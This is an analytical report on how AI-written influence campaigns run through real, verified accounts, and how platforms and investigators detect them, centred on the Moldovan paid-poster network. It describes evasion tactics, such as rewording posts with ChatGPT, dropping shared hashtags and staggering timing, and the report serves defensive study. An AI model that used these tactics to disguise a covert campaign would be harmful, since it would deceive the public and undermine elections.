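# Detecting AI-written influence operations run through real people's accounts

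## What a verified account proves and what it leaves open

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operator, the person or body that directs it, may be a government, a party, a company or a firm that sells the service to any of them. For years operators worked largely through invented people, with one employee running dozens of accounts under false names. Platforms learned to look for signs of this, such as twenty profiles on one phone, a stolen photograph or the same paragraph on many accounts. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models, the AI systems that write text, to remove the clue of repeated wording, since a model can word one message differently for every account.

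Personhood verification checks that an account belongs to a real human, ideally one account per human, without necessarily revealing who. It is an obvious defense against invented people, but it does much less against an operator who uses real ones. A recruit is a real person who posts for an operator, whether for pay, as a volunteer or without knowing it. The recruit's account is genuine, meaning that the person it claims to belong to holds and uses it. When AI-written or centrally written text goes out through that account as the holder's own words, the operator is laundering the text. The account still correctly passes every check, because its holder is real and does use it.

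To find such an operation, investigators have to look at how accounts behave, how they are connected and how their posts are written. The evidence on whether this works is patchy, and few documented cases combine a real, verified person, AI-written text and covert direction.

### Four checks that share one word

"Verified" can mean that a human was present, that the holder is a unique human, that the platform knows the holder's legal identity, or that somebody paid.

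The easiest thing for verification to show is that a person is present. A passkey is a sign-in key on a phone or laptop that the holder unlocks with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, so someone has to be there, but the same person can do this for thirty accounts. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), this is a known weakness of passkeys in the scheme that the discussion site Reddit announced in March 2026, because the site cannot tell one person with many accounts from many people. Rijo (2026), in *WHOOP Humans lets 3 million members share health data with friends*, reported on a social network that arrived in November. WHOOP, the company behind it, says that every account traces to a wearable that reads the member's heartbeat. This is good evidence of a living person, but it doesn't clearly show that each person has only one account.

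Proving that a person is unique requires comparing them with everyone already enrolled. The best-known attempt is World ID, from World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Its spherical camera, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises and confirms that they are a unique human before the project issues an ID. Zoom's business customers got the system in October 2026 (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Software matches the Orb image against a live selfie and the video feed, and a "Human" badge then appears on the participant's tile. World had announced the Zoom plan in April, along with a deal with the dating app Tinder.

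A legal identity check ties the account to a name in a government's records. Criminals can fake it, although it is the most intrusive check and sounds like the strongest. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. Age checks are similar and easy to mistake for legal identity checks. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* describes face scans by the company Persona on those platforms, which are meant to establish that a user is old enough.

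A paid badge proves only that someone paid for it. Elon Musk said one reason for introducing paid subscriptions at Twitter, now X, was to make running many bots expensive, which is fair but limited reasoning. Adler and colleagues objected that fees weigh most on poorer users and do little against abuse that earns more than the fee. An operator who already pays recruits can also pay for their subscriptions.

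Reddit's scheme is the most instructive of the current ones because the company is so clear about what it doesn't check. The site removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day and asks for verification only when an account looks automated. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that it relies on passkeys and Face ID for now, with World ID under consideration and government documents reserved for countries whose laws require them. Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* quotes chief executive Steve Huffman as asking "is there actually a human using Reddit right now", regardless of the tools that human uses. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, adds that the speed at which an account writes or posts can trigger a check, and that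 writing posts with AI breaks no sitewide rule, though moderators of individual communities may forbid it. So a recruit who pastes in chatbot text at an ordinary pace would probably never face the check, and would pass it if they did. Platforms could still act against such a recruit under their rules on authentic accounts and coordination.

### From issuer to pseudonym

The strongest design on offer is the personhood credential, the subject of the 2024 paper by Adler and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and some twenty other organisations. A credential of this kind lets its holder show a website that they are a real person while revealing nothing else. The paper sketches several ways to build one. A typical version works like this:

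1. A person enrols with an issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that the person is real and has not enrolled before. It can use an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people who have already enrolled.
2. The person receives a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The issuer puts the public key on its list of valid credentials. The private key stays with the holder, and the issuer never sees it.
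3. A website asks for proof of personhood. The holder's device proves that it has a private key matching some entry on the issuer's list, without disclosing which entry. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The device also computes a number, the nullifier, from the credential and the website's identity. In symbols, n = f(k, s), where k is the holder's secret and s the site. The same credential always gives the same n on the same site, so the site can see that it has met this credential before. On another site the number is different, and nobody can work back from either number to the credential or match the two.

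The nullifier serves as the holder's pseudonym on that one service. The service can use it to limit the number of accounts per credential and to stop a banned person from returning under a new name with the same credential. The limit per person is a little looser, because Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers to keep any one of them from gaining too much power. Someone who enrols with three issuers could hold three accounts on a site that accepts all three and allows one account per credential.

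None of the four steps involves the posts. The holder gives a proof about a key when signing up or at a later renewal, and that proof doesn't show who wrote a post, who asked for it or whether anyone was paid. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone could spread disinformation by posting misleading AI text from their single verified account. They argue that this person will struggle to make the message go viral without controlling other accounts that seem independent.

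Limiting the number of accounts per person works against one person with a thousand bots, but it is much weaker against an operator who can pay recruits. Five hundred recruits bring five hundred valid credentials and can amplify one another as independent people, because the credentials show only that they are different people. For such an operator, the limit amounts to a labour cost. It still helps because hiring people is slower than copying software, recruits can talk to journalists, and a banned recruit can't return to that service for as long as the credential system holds.

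Nobody can link a credential's use on one service to its use on another, so a recruit who pushes the same line on three platforms appears as three unrelated pseudonyms. This privacy protection is deliberate, meant to shield dissidents among others, and it seems the right choice. But investigators need evidence other than the credential to connect the accounts.

### Credentials for rent

A holder can also pass the credential on. Adler and colleagues concede that this is difficult to prevent. They warn that if people can lend credentials in secret, "authentication farms" may emerge, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI systems. They compare this with the existing trade in which bots send CAPTCHA puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent. If enough people hand over verified accounts, a credential will no longer show that a person is still using the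 account.

The proposed remedies for sold and rented credentials are to limit each person to one per issuer and to require regular renewal. With that limit, few credentials are for sale, and a seller gives up something they may need later. Short expiry dates and periodic re-checks make a bought credential stop working, because the buyer cannot present the original holder's face or passport. These measures work best against outright sale. A rental can survive them if the holder turns up for each renewal and then hands the account back. The gap between checks can be long. Zoom's "Human" badge lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend that to 30 days. Renewal does nothing about a recruit who keeps the account and posts what the operator sends, because the recruit can pass every check.

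World's early history suggests that people might rent out something so personal. Torpey recounts that Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025 after finding that the project had obtained consent by handing out its cryptocurrency, and that in October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator concluded that such incentives were "undue influence". This is indirect evidence at best, because those people were enrolling, not renting, but it does show that the promise of a token was enough to bring many people to the scanner.

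Goldstein and colleagues anticipated most of this in a study that grew out of a 2021 workshop. They wrote that operators could hire cheap labour to pass proof-of-humanness checks, and that the checks would not stop a person from pasting a model's output into a post. The checks could prevent full automation, such as an account set up to publish a harmless model-written post every few hours while its human operator logs in only for the political ones. They doubted that the cost would deter a well-funded body such as the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. They also raised a possibility that they thought nobody had explored properly: passing the check might make an operator's account more believable. If so, verification would make each recruit more valuable. This study and the credentials paper offer reasoning about what operators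 would do but no documented cases, so evidence on real people posting for hidden sponsors has to come from elsewhere.

### How AI text reaches a genuine account

There are at least six routes, and they leave different traces.

- An operator pays recruits, by the post or by the month, and either supplies the text or has them produce it with a chatbot. Undercover reporting from Moldova describes a paid network.
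- An employer, which could be a ministry as easily as a company, has its staff post from their own accounts. The money is an ordinary salary and the instruction might be no more than a strong hint from a manager.
- Volunteers pick up ready-made text from a campaign's channel and post it because they agree with it. If the campaign is open about this, it is ordinary politics. It becomes an influence operation when someone hides who runs the channel.
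- Staff can post for an operator unawares. A communications assistant publishes what an agency sends over and has no idea that the agency has a second client.
- A holder rents out the account and the operator posts directly. Strictly this is no longer a genuine account, because the holder has stopped using it, but any badge it earned stays in place.
- A user reads an AI-written argument, finds it convincing and repeats it. Nobody directs this person, and to call them a recruit would stretch the word to cover anyone who was ever persuaded of anything.

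When an account is rented, the operator has to log in, perhaps from a new device in a new country, and a platform can see that. Paid recruits, employees and volunteers use their own phones, so their device records look normal, but the effect of their instructions is still visible, because people who otherwise have little in common do the same thing at about the same time. Users who have been persuaded show neither sign, and an outside observer correctly sees a person with an opinion. No method should be expected to flag persuaded users, and one that did would be doing something wrong.

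### Three families of signal

Most of the old clues were signs of fakery. With genuine accounts an investigator needs signs of direction, and these fall into three families.

A behavioural signal is evidence from what an account does and when. If sixty accounts that are normally active at varied hours each publish exactly three posts about a port contract between 9:00 and 9:30 on weekday mornings, and none about it at weekends, they appear to be following a task list.

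A network signal comes from links between accounts. Suppose forty people in different towns, who do not follow one another, keep sharing the same little-read articles within an hour of publication for months. No single share would be suspicious, but the pattern needs an explanation.

Stylometric signals come from measurable writing habits. For example, a woman who has posted for six years in short lines without capital letters, mostly about her dogs, might begin to publish tidy, well-punctuated paragraphs, but only about a referendum. Somebody or something else may be writing those paragraphs. An AI-text detector, which scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, is one stylometric tool. Its score alone is weak evidence that someone else is directing the account, because many ordinary users draft posts with AI.

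All three examples could have innocent explanations. The sixty accounts might belong to trade unionists with a shared calendar, and the woman might have a daughter who studies law. Such explanations matter more when there are many innocent accounts, as there always are.

### How often a good detector is wrong

Suppose 500 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to recruits. A detector that catches 90% of the recruits and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts (its false positive rate) would be very good by the standards of most classifiers. It would correctly flag 450 recruits, but it would also flag 9,995 of the 999,500 innocent accounts, for a total of 10,445 flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 4.3%, so about 22 of every 23 flagged accounts would belong to innocent people.

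Researchers often report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Given one random recruit and one random innocent account, this yes-or-no detector flags only the recruit with probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. It flags both or neither with probability 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108, and these ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.891 + 0.054 = 0.945.

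The detector has an AUC of 0.945 but a precision of only 4.3% because precision, unlike AUC, depends on how rare recruits are. If half of the million accounts were recruits, the AUC would still be 0.945, but the precision would be about 99%. A study that tests its method on equal numbers of recruited and ordinary accounts can therefore report high precision that would fall sharply on a live platform.

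Requiring more evidence per account improves precision. Suppose the platform acts only when a second signal, independent of the first and equally accurate, also flags the account. The second signal flags 90% of the 450 recruits, or 405, and 1% of the 9,995 innocent accounts, or about 100. Precision rises to about 80%, but the platform misses another 45 recruits. The odds that an account belongs to a recruit start at roughly 1 to 2,000. Each flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.01, or 90, so one flag gives about 1 to 22 and two give about 4 to 1.

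All of that assumes the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent account that trips one alarm is no more likely to trip another. Real signals seldom are, because a single innocent reason for posting tends to set off several alarms. Members of a football supporters' club, for example, post in a burst after a goal, share the same clip and use the same phrases, which trips all three families of signal at once. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, studied repetitive posting on Reddit and stress that it does not always indicate automation, since people also post in bot-like ways by hand for their own purposes. Someone who does that will look odd on both timing and wording.

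Suppose the second signal also flags one in five of the accounts the first wrongly flagged, instead of the one in a hundred expected if the signals were independent. Then 1,999 innocent accounts remain beside the 405 recruits, and precision falls to about 17%. If the second signal flags exactly the same innocent people as the first, it rules out none of them. But if both signals tend to catch the same recruits, the true hits rise from 405 towards 450.

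These figures limit what a platform can fairly do with a flag. At 4% precision, it can queue accounts for human review if it has enough reviewers, but it cannot fairly suspend them, especially where a ban follows the personhood credential and a wrongly banned person has no way to start again. According to PPC Land, Reddit users raised a similar worry in March 2026 that a false flag could lead to a demand for biometric data, and that hostile users could report people with minority views to trigger one. Signals are more likely to be independent when they come from different sources, such as a platform's record of who posted when and an AI company's record of who asked for the text. Two measurements of the same burst of posts are nearly the same signal.

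## Undercover reporting on paid posters in Moldova

Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. The governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) and President Maia Sandu wanted the country to join the European Union. Ilan Shor, an oligarch who had fled to Moscow, ran a political machine that opposed them. From late 2024 it trained Moldovans to post propaganda on TikTok and Facebook, and later paid them for it. Reporters from three newsrooms joined as recruits, so the public record, unusually, covers every step from instruction to payment.

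The case clearly involved real people under covert direction, but its AI element is weaker. Supervisors, known in the network as "curators", told recruits to use ChatGPT, but none of the investigations measured how many posts AI wrote. Personhood verification was not involved, and many accounts used invented names, so strictly they were not genuine.

### From a phone call to the payroll

In 2024, Natalia Zaharescu, a reporter for the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, infiltrated Shor's network as an activist named "Irina Zahar". The newspaper published its findings and revealed her identity, but "Irina" stayed on the network's contact list. A week after the second part of the investigation appeared, Shor's Victory Bloc phoned to offer her free training on social networks. She accepted, and Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin’s Digital Army* (2025) describes the next four months.

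The training took place in a Telegram group of 55 people, with video tutorials by day and a group call at about eight in the evening. Russian-speaking curators taught members to hide their phone numbers, avoid their real names and use a VPN, which conceals where a user is connecting from. By the end of December a second training group had about 500 members. Early in 2025 the curators moved the most reliable trainees into a new project, InfoLider, whose members the English-language reports call InfoLeaders. A curator later said that the organisers had phoned 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers and ended up with a little over 200 InfoLeaders, or about one in a hundred of those they phoned.

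Zaharescu didn't last. In March the curators asked for her identity and bank details, she gave them those of her exposed alias, and a few days later they removed her from the group without paying her. A colleague, Măriuța Nistor, entered through the April training as "Ludmila" and stayed until the election campaign. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* sets out how the work ran once she was in:

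1. A private Telegram channel for her region issued a topic and a line to take, about every two days.
2. She wrote a post on it for Facebook or TikTok.
3. She sent the link to a Telegram chatbot, where somebody checked it and approved or rejected it. Her tally for June was 29 links submitted and 26 approved.
4. At the end of the month the curators worked out her pay from the approved links.

She received 70 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, on 11 July and another 60 on 13 September. Most recruits seem to have received roubles through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions. A curator offered to send others euros to their Moldovan cards.

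One curator described a monthly plan of around 100 posts that paid 3,000 lei for completing more than 80% of it, 2,800 lei for 61 to 80% and a minimum of 600 lei for 30 to 40%. The BBC's undercover reporter heard the same top figure, about $170 a month, according to Radio Moldova's *Russia-funded network bribing Moldovans in election interference plot, BBC finds*. At that rate, a post costs the operator about two dollars, and 200 recruits on full pay cost $34,000 a month. A one-account rule therefore adds little labour cost.

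When the July payments ran late, the recruits complained in the chat, and one wrote that they no longer felt like working. The curators stopped issuing assignments for about ten days until the money came. Other recruits had tried to cheat by reposting old material and submitting the links as new work.

### What showed from outside

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that investigates online manipulation, had been monitoring the network from outside since January 2025. The BBC gave it 90 accounts to compare with its own data. DFRLab's *Paid to post* reports 253 accounts (although the platform counts add up to 248) and 28,708 posts with about 55 million views, excluding likes. Radio Moldova's summary of the BBC findings attributes all these views to TikTok, but DFRLab counted them across TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The average is roughly 1,900 views per post,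 and one person can account for many views.

Hashtags were the clearest trace. Recruits could reword a post but had to copy the hashtags exactly, and the curators admitted to deliberately misspelling some of them to track a campaign. Almost nobody else makes the same mistake, so a search for the tag returns little except the network's own posts. Anyone who notices the tag can run this search, and its false positive rate is close to zero, which no measure of posting times could match.

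One burst of videos can be traced to the order behind it. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) counted 106 new videos from the network on 19 May 2025, the day after Romania's presidential run-off. Of these, 77 had the same set of hashtags in Romanian and Russian, including "Moldovan scenario". When Nistor joined the southern channel in June and read back through it, she found the instruction telling recruits to say that the Moldovan scenario was repeating itself, with people voting for one candidate and another winning. DFRLab had not seen this message when it inferred that the posts were coordinated, and the message confirmed that they were.

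The network also rehearsed coordinated posting. Over the New Year the curators ran a "flash mob" in which recruits filmed themselves dancing to the same tune and posted the clips under the same hashtags. They offered iPhones to the ten who drew the most views. DFRLab found only 22 to 27 posts for each of those hashtags, from a training group of up to 500 people. That is very few for TikTok, and a system looking for unusual volume would probably miss them. On 14 January the curators held a surprise drill to see how fast the team could react, sending out a text, a video and hashtags supporting Anna Mihalachi, a woman whom Sandu had sued. Ziarul de Gardă found dozens of similar or identical posts from the same day.

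These exercises gave the accounts matching posting histories. DFRLab compared two TikTok accounts and found that both had posted the dance, then the message about Mihalachi, then attacks on Ion Ceban, the mayor of Chișinău. Plenty of people might share one of these, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason why two strangers would open accounts and post all three in the same order, since the topics have little in common besides being on the task list.

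Recruits also had orders to like, share and comment on one another's posts, which links their accounts in a dense cluster. Supporters of an ordinary party do this too, so it is weaker evidence of a paid operation.

The last trace was a change of party on 13 September, two weeks before the vote, when a curator announced that the project had new friends, the Moldova Mare party of Victoria Furtună. The recruits he selected to promote it had to delete everything about the Victory Bloc from their accounts. DFRLab saw themes, language and images from the old campaign reappear under the new party's name. But only 299 of the 28,708 posts, about 1%, mention Moldova Mare, while 27% mention PAS. The deletions might have been a better signal than the new posts, because it looks strange when accounts all remove the same party's material within a few days. Only the platform, or somebody who had archived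 the accounts, could see that.

DFRLab picked its accounts partly because their posting patterns and themes matched what the reporters had described, so we would expect them to resemble one another. Some may belong to unpaid sympathisers who copied what they saw. DFRLab doesn't say how many of the 253 accounts belonged to people known to be in the Telegram groups, so readers can't calculate the method's precision.

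### How the traces faded

The curators understood the problem and changed their instructions to address it. In February one of them, "Adam", told recruits that the project would have to become a personalised bot farm, in which it would look "as if several different people are spreading various news items".

In mid-January recruits received a finished text. A week later, for the attack on the mayor, they received sample posts to modify slightly. On 8 February a curator recommended humour, folk songs and ChatGPT for rewording, so that the texts would differ. The BBC's reporter, who joined a separate group run by a coordinator named Alina Juk, was also taught to use ChatGPT and warned that too much AI would stop the posts looking organic. By June recruits had to add "personal" posts on topics of their own choosing. According to DFRLab, in the later stages the curators avoided shared campaign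 hashtags in favour of generic ones. "Moldova" became the most common tag, with 6,849 uses in Romanian and 6,151 in Russian. Such a tag doesn't help an investigator separate campaign posts from unrelated ones, such as holiday videos, that also carry it.

The timing of posts also became looser. A curator explained that the regions received some topics days apart, so that the South could start discussing a subject before the Centre and North picked it up. This looks much more like a story spreading naturally than 200 simultaneous posts would. An investigator who searches for accounts posting within the same hour would still find the regional groups, with perhaps 70 people in each, but would have trouble linking them to each other.

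But the operation could not hide everything, because the curators had to count the work. Each task required links to a TikTok video, a Facebook post and a Facebook Reel, so a full month of 30 tasks came to 90 links. This produces a steady stream of matching posts on the two platforms, although TikTok and Meta would have to compare records to see it. "Personal" posts could have helped disguise the accounts, and an early version of the rules asked for a weekly post about a hobby. By July, however, a curator was telling recruits that meatball recipes would not count, because even personal posts needed a political, social or news angle. Accounts that post only what earns money look less like those of ordinary people.

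Some old habits also survived the new policy. Tags accusing PAS of theft and corruption stayed among the twenty most common, and "voice of the people" appeared at least 3,180 times. New wording in July also did not hide what an account had posted in January. An operator could remove that trace only by deleting the posts or starting new accounts, which would have no followers. In July the curators were pressing recruits to reach 1,000 to 1,500 Facebook friends before election day, and starting again would have made that target harder to reach.

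Most of the accounts were no longer on the platforms when DFRLab published its report in September 2025. DFRLab doesn't explain what evidence the platforms acted on.

### A looser version in Romania

DFRLab saw supporters organised in the same way during Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Constitutional Court annulled after Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, unexpectedly won the first round. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes a central Telegram channel, Propagator, that handed out more than 1,800 photos and videos and directed supporters to 41 county groups. Moderators repeatedly asked people to edit the material before posting so that platforms would not treat it as spam, and they published video-editing tutorials. Moldova's curators later ran similar classes.

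The biggest difference is that Romania's posters appear to have been volunteers. The main channel had almost 8,000 subscribers, and Georgescu's own social media profiles led supporters to the county groups. No chatbot counted links to calculate wages. Up to a point this is ordinary campaigning, and DFRLab says that such coordination isn't inherently illegal. But the campaign also benefited from paid influencers who did not disclose the payments, which is much closer to the Moldovan case. DFRLab had found no tie to Russian-affiliated groups at that time. Two operations can therefore have nearly the same structure and leave much the same public traces, but differ in who is paying and whether the posters are hiding it, which are the points that matter most.

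### One verified account each

How much of the Moldovan network would have survived if TikTok and Facebook had required a personhood credential and allowed one account per person?

A limit of one account per person would probably have made the network smaller. In January Adam advised each recruit to have three accounts by 1 February, ones "you don't care about losing". He may have meant three on every platform or one on each of three. If the 173 TikTok accounts in DFRLab's data came from people with three each, about 58 people were behind them and the limit would have removed two thirds of the accounts, but if each person had one, it would have removed none. The actual share is probably in between, as at least one recruit told the group about keeping an additional account on both Facebook and TikTok for party work.

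The larger effect would probably come from the consequences of getting caught. Adam's advice depends on accounts being disposable, but a ban tied to a credential lasts, and the recruit would also lose the account they used to talk to friends. Some people would refuse to risk that for at most $170 a month. Recruits who worked for both the Victory Bloc and InfoLider would also have struggled, because curators told them to keep the two apart, which was easy to do with a second account. With only one account, they would have had to delete the party link or leave it in the same posting history.

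The rest of the operation would have continued as before, including the pseudonyms, the mutual likes and the chatbot that counted links. The curators could also have asked for more people. They were already urging recruits to bring in friends, acquaintances and relatives, and even those who never used TikTok could have provided an account.

### What only an insider could establish

By infiltrating the operation, the reporters confirmed facts that posting data can only suggest. They saw the instructions before the posts existed, which shows that the posts were directed. They also heard curators explain how to avoid looking like a team, which shows that the curators meant to hide the coordination. Nistor was paid for approved links.

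The source of the money is a little less certain. Ziarul de Gardă could not trace the sender of the cryptocurrency. Adam told recruits that the pay came "directly from Moscow", but he may well have exaggerated his backing because they were still waiting for wages. The use of Promsvyazbank accounts supports his claim, and the BBC recorded Juk asking for money from Moscow, though it could not tell who was sending it. The best evidence of Shor's role is that a curator, explaining the late wages, said InfoLider and the Victory Bloc shared the same accounting.

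Undercover reporting can also support criminal convictions. Nistor (2026) reported in *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În Slujba Moscovei”, condamnați* that a court had convicted three people featured in the newspaper's 2024 undercover investigation of electoral corruption and given them suspended sentences. The case was based on that investigation and concerned the earlier network, not the paid posters.

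The undercover reporting also corrects some reasonable mistakes. In August 2025 DFRLab noticed accounts that had once shared family pictures and then turned to propaganda, and suggested that someone had hijacked, stolen or repurposed them. Some may simply have belonged to recruits. DFRLab also thought that the operators might be keeping accounts under 1,000 followers on purpose, because Meta's research data leaves such accounts out, but the curators were in fact pushing for growth. In *Tactici, tehnici și proceduri de manipulare folosite de Rusia* (2025), Moldova's state centre against disinformation, the Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracararea Dezinformării, took similar usernames on accounts pushing "voice of the people" and other tags as a sign of automation or batch creation. Some of those accounts may well have been fake, but "voice of the people" was also one of the favourite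 tags of the InfoLeaders, who were real people.

Infiltration can't show how common such networks are. Each reporter saw only a few chat groups, and the figure of 200 InfoLeaders comes from a curator's memory. There were evidently other groups. Moldova Live's *Five months undercover* recounts how NordNews journalists spent five months in another part of Shor's organisation and carried out tasks for three parties. Rusu, Curăraru and Muravschi (2025), in *The Russian Disinformation Network in Moldova*, tried to count accounts from outside for the Moldovan group WatchDog.MD. They found 910 accounts and pages spreading pro-Russian messages, and judged that real people ran 512 of them and altered the content to avoid detection. But they searched by keyword and hashtag, so their method would tend to miss recruits who had stopped using the shared tags. It also can't distinguish paid posters from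 volunteers.

The same question came up again in October 2026, when Moldova's Socialist Party told the electoral commission that it had no connection with a network of TikTok accounts promoting its candidate for governor of the Gagauzia region (Ursachi, 2026, *PSRM a sesizat CEC cu privire la rețeaua de conturi*). The party may be telling the truth, since supporters, a rival hoping to embarrass it or a hidden sponsor could have created the network. The posts alone are unlikely to show who did.

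## What social media platforms report when they remove networks

A platform can see which phone an account runs on, information that neither the reporters in Moldova nor DFRLab had. Some platforms publish part of what they learn in takedown reports, which describe the operations they have removed. These reports document covert direction well and increasingly cover AI-written text. They contain very little about real people posting from their own accounts, partly because the platforms' rules mostly target fake accounts.

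### Seven networks in Meta's 2026 reports

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives the most detail. The first five networks in the table come from Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August. The last two come from Meta's March report.

| Network and accounts removed | Who held the accounts | What led Meta to it | AI-written text | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
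| France and Spain, probably freelancers working for Russians: 8 Facebook, 6 Instagram | Fake profiles, some apparently from account farms | Not stated | Some AI use, type not stated | 184,200 on Pages, 5,400 on Instagram |
| Influence-for-hire business in Israel: 215 Facebook, 1,044 Instagram | Invented news outlets and activists, plus automated fakes | Investigation of suspected activity in the region | Yes, mass-produced comments | 32,500 on Pages, 248,000 on Instagram |
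| Russia, behind a made-up think tank: 7 Facebook, 8 Instagram | Invented analysts and journalists | Tip from OpenAI | Probably, in profiles and research articles | About 200 on each |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: 72 Facebook, 16 Instagram | Invented journalists and amplifier accounts | Not stated | Yes, website articles | 500 on Instagram |
| Iran, aimed at Americans: 4 Facebook, 31 Instagram | Invented American students and activists | Internal investigation | Some AI content, type not stated | 79,400 on Instagram |
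| Pakistani military's media wing: 23 Facebook, 14 Instagram | Invented people from Balochistan, with stolen photos | Tip from another company | Yes, posts, comments and articles | 64,000 on Pages, 5,000 on Instagram |
| Iran, at an early stage: 8 Facebook, 294 Instagram | Invented Americans and others | Shared infrastructure and behaviour | Not mentioned, but AI profile photos | 15 on Pages, 41,000 on Instagram |

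All seven networks relied on fake accounts. The French and Spanish network comes closest to using recruits, because its freelancers were real people hired for the work, but they used fake profiles. If they had posted as themselves, Meta would have had no false identity to act on.

Meta found generative AI in every network in the August report. It says detection still works because it caught these networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which operators find hard to evade even with AI. It seldom explains which signal exposed which network. The best examples it gives are identical stories that different accounts posted in quick succession, in the Ukrainian and Bulgarian case, and dormant Pages in another Russian operation that all changed their names at once, just before a campaign aimed at Hungary's election. Two of the seven investigations began with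 a tip from another company rather than with Meta's own signals.

Follower counts give only a rough idea of reach. The early-stage Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers, but Meta judged that real communities had barely engaged with it. The Israeli business ran clusters of automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular, an arrangement it called "Mother-Child". Some of its 248,000 followers may have been its own accounts.

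### What a phone at home gives away

DiResta (2026) helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which spent years checking platforms' takedowns from outside. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, she lists signals that platforms can see and outsiders can't: IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Most of these signals work because an operator with many fake accounts has to share something among them, and people recruited to post from their own accounts share much less.

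An IP address identifies an internet connection and gives its approximate location. Two hundred accounts that claim to be in Texas but share one connection in another country are easy to spot, so operators route their traffic through proxies, which are intermediary servers in the claimed location. A recruit at home has a real local connection and needs no proxy. The Moldovan curators may have made their recruits easier to find by teaching them to use a VPN, although many ordinary people use one too.

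Device records help detect recruits only when they keep extra accounts, as the Moldovan curators advised them to. A strict rule of one account per person would therefore remove the device evidence that might have exposed the recruits.

Login records can expose a rented account, but a recruit logs in from their usual places. A platform might notice that many recruits open the app shortly after an instruction goes out, but Meta and TikTok don't know when instructions are sent on Telegram.

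Connections among accounts include shared recovery numbers, shared control of a Page and the accounts that pay for advertising. Payment can be revealing. For example, the Russian network with the made-up think tank aimed mainly at France but paid for some of its advertisements in Guatemalan quetzales. Recruits who only post don't need an advertising account or a shared Page, but their likes and comments on one another's posts are still visible, as are copies of the same video and deletions on the same day.

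Only coordinated activity, such as likes and matching videos, remains good evidence when an operator recruits real people. Other networks have to disguise their shared devices and locations. One Iranian network in Meta's August report kept separate staff and devices for each of its brands and used proxies, while a Russian one registered its accounts with phone numbers from the countries its characters supposedly lived in. Two hundred Moldovans using their own phones need none of these precautions. Outside investigators can also see public likes and matching videos, so the platform loses much of its advantage over them, though it still has a more complete record.

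Login records would still help in cases like one from October 2026. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes research by Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, on a long-running Chinese campaign. One account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, but had started posting pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika couldn't determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. X could at least check for a login from a new device or country on the day the subject changed, but it might still be unable to tell a theft from a sale unless the owner complained.

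### Rules that need a false identity

Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's policy on this behaviour covers networks that mislead people "using false identities", and the company stresses that it judges accounts by their behaviour and ignores what they post. A recruit who posts under their own name has no false identity, and Meta has no reason under this policy to object to the post itself.

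TikTok (2025) prohibits covert influence operations, in which "networks of accounts misleadingly work together" to influence public discussion of important social issues. Read literally, the rule covers recruits who use their real names, because hiding that they work together is misleading. But fake accounts are prominent in the cases TikTok publicises. South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* describes three networks that created fake accounts to favour certain politicians. Before Israel's election in October 2026, TikTok removed 1,431 accounts that impersonated candidates and officials, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026).

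In October 2025 TikTok reported that it had removed five networks, with at least 7,593 accounts, in August and September. They had promoted pro-Russian politicians in Moldova and tried to discredit its government. The dates fit the disappearance of most of the accounts DFRLab had been following. But even if all 173 TikTok accounts in DFRLab's data were among those removed, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

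### Querdenken and the rule for real people

Meta, then called Facebook, went furthest towards a rule for genuine accounts in September 2021. A leaked internal report on the January 2021 US Capitol riot had already found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", according to Inquirer Technology's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes*.

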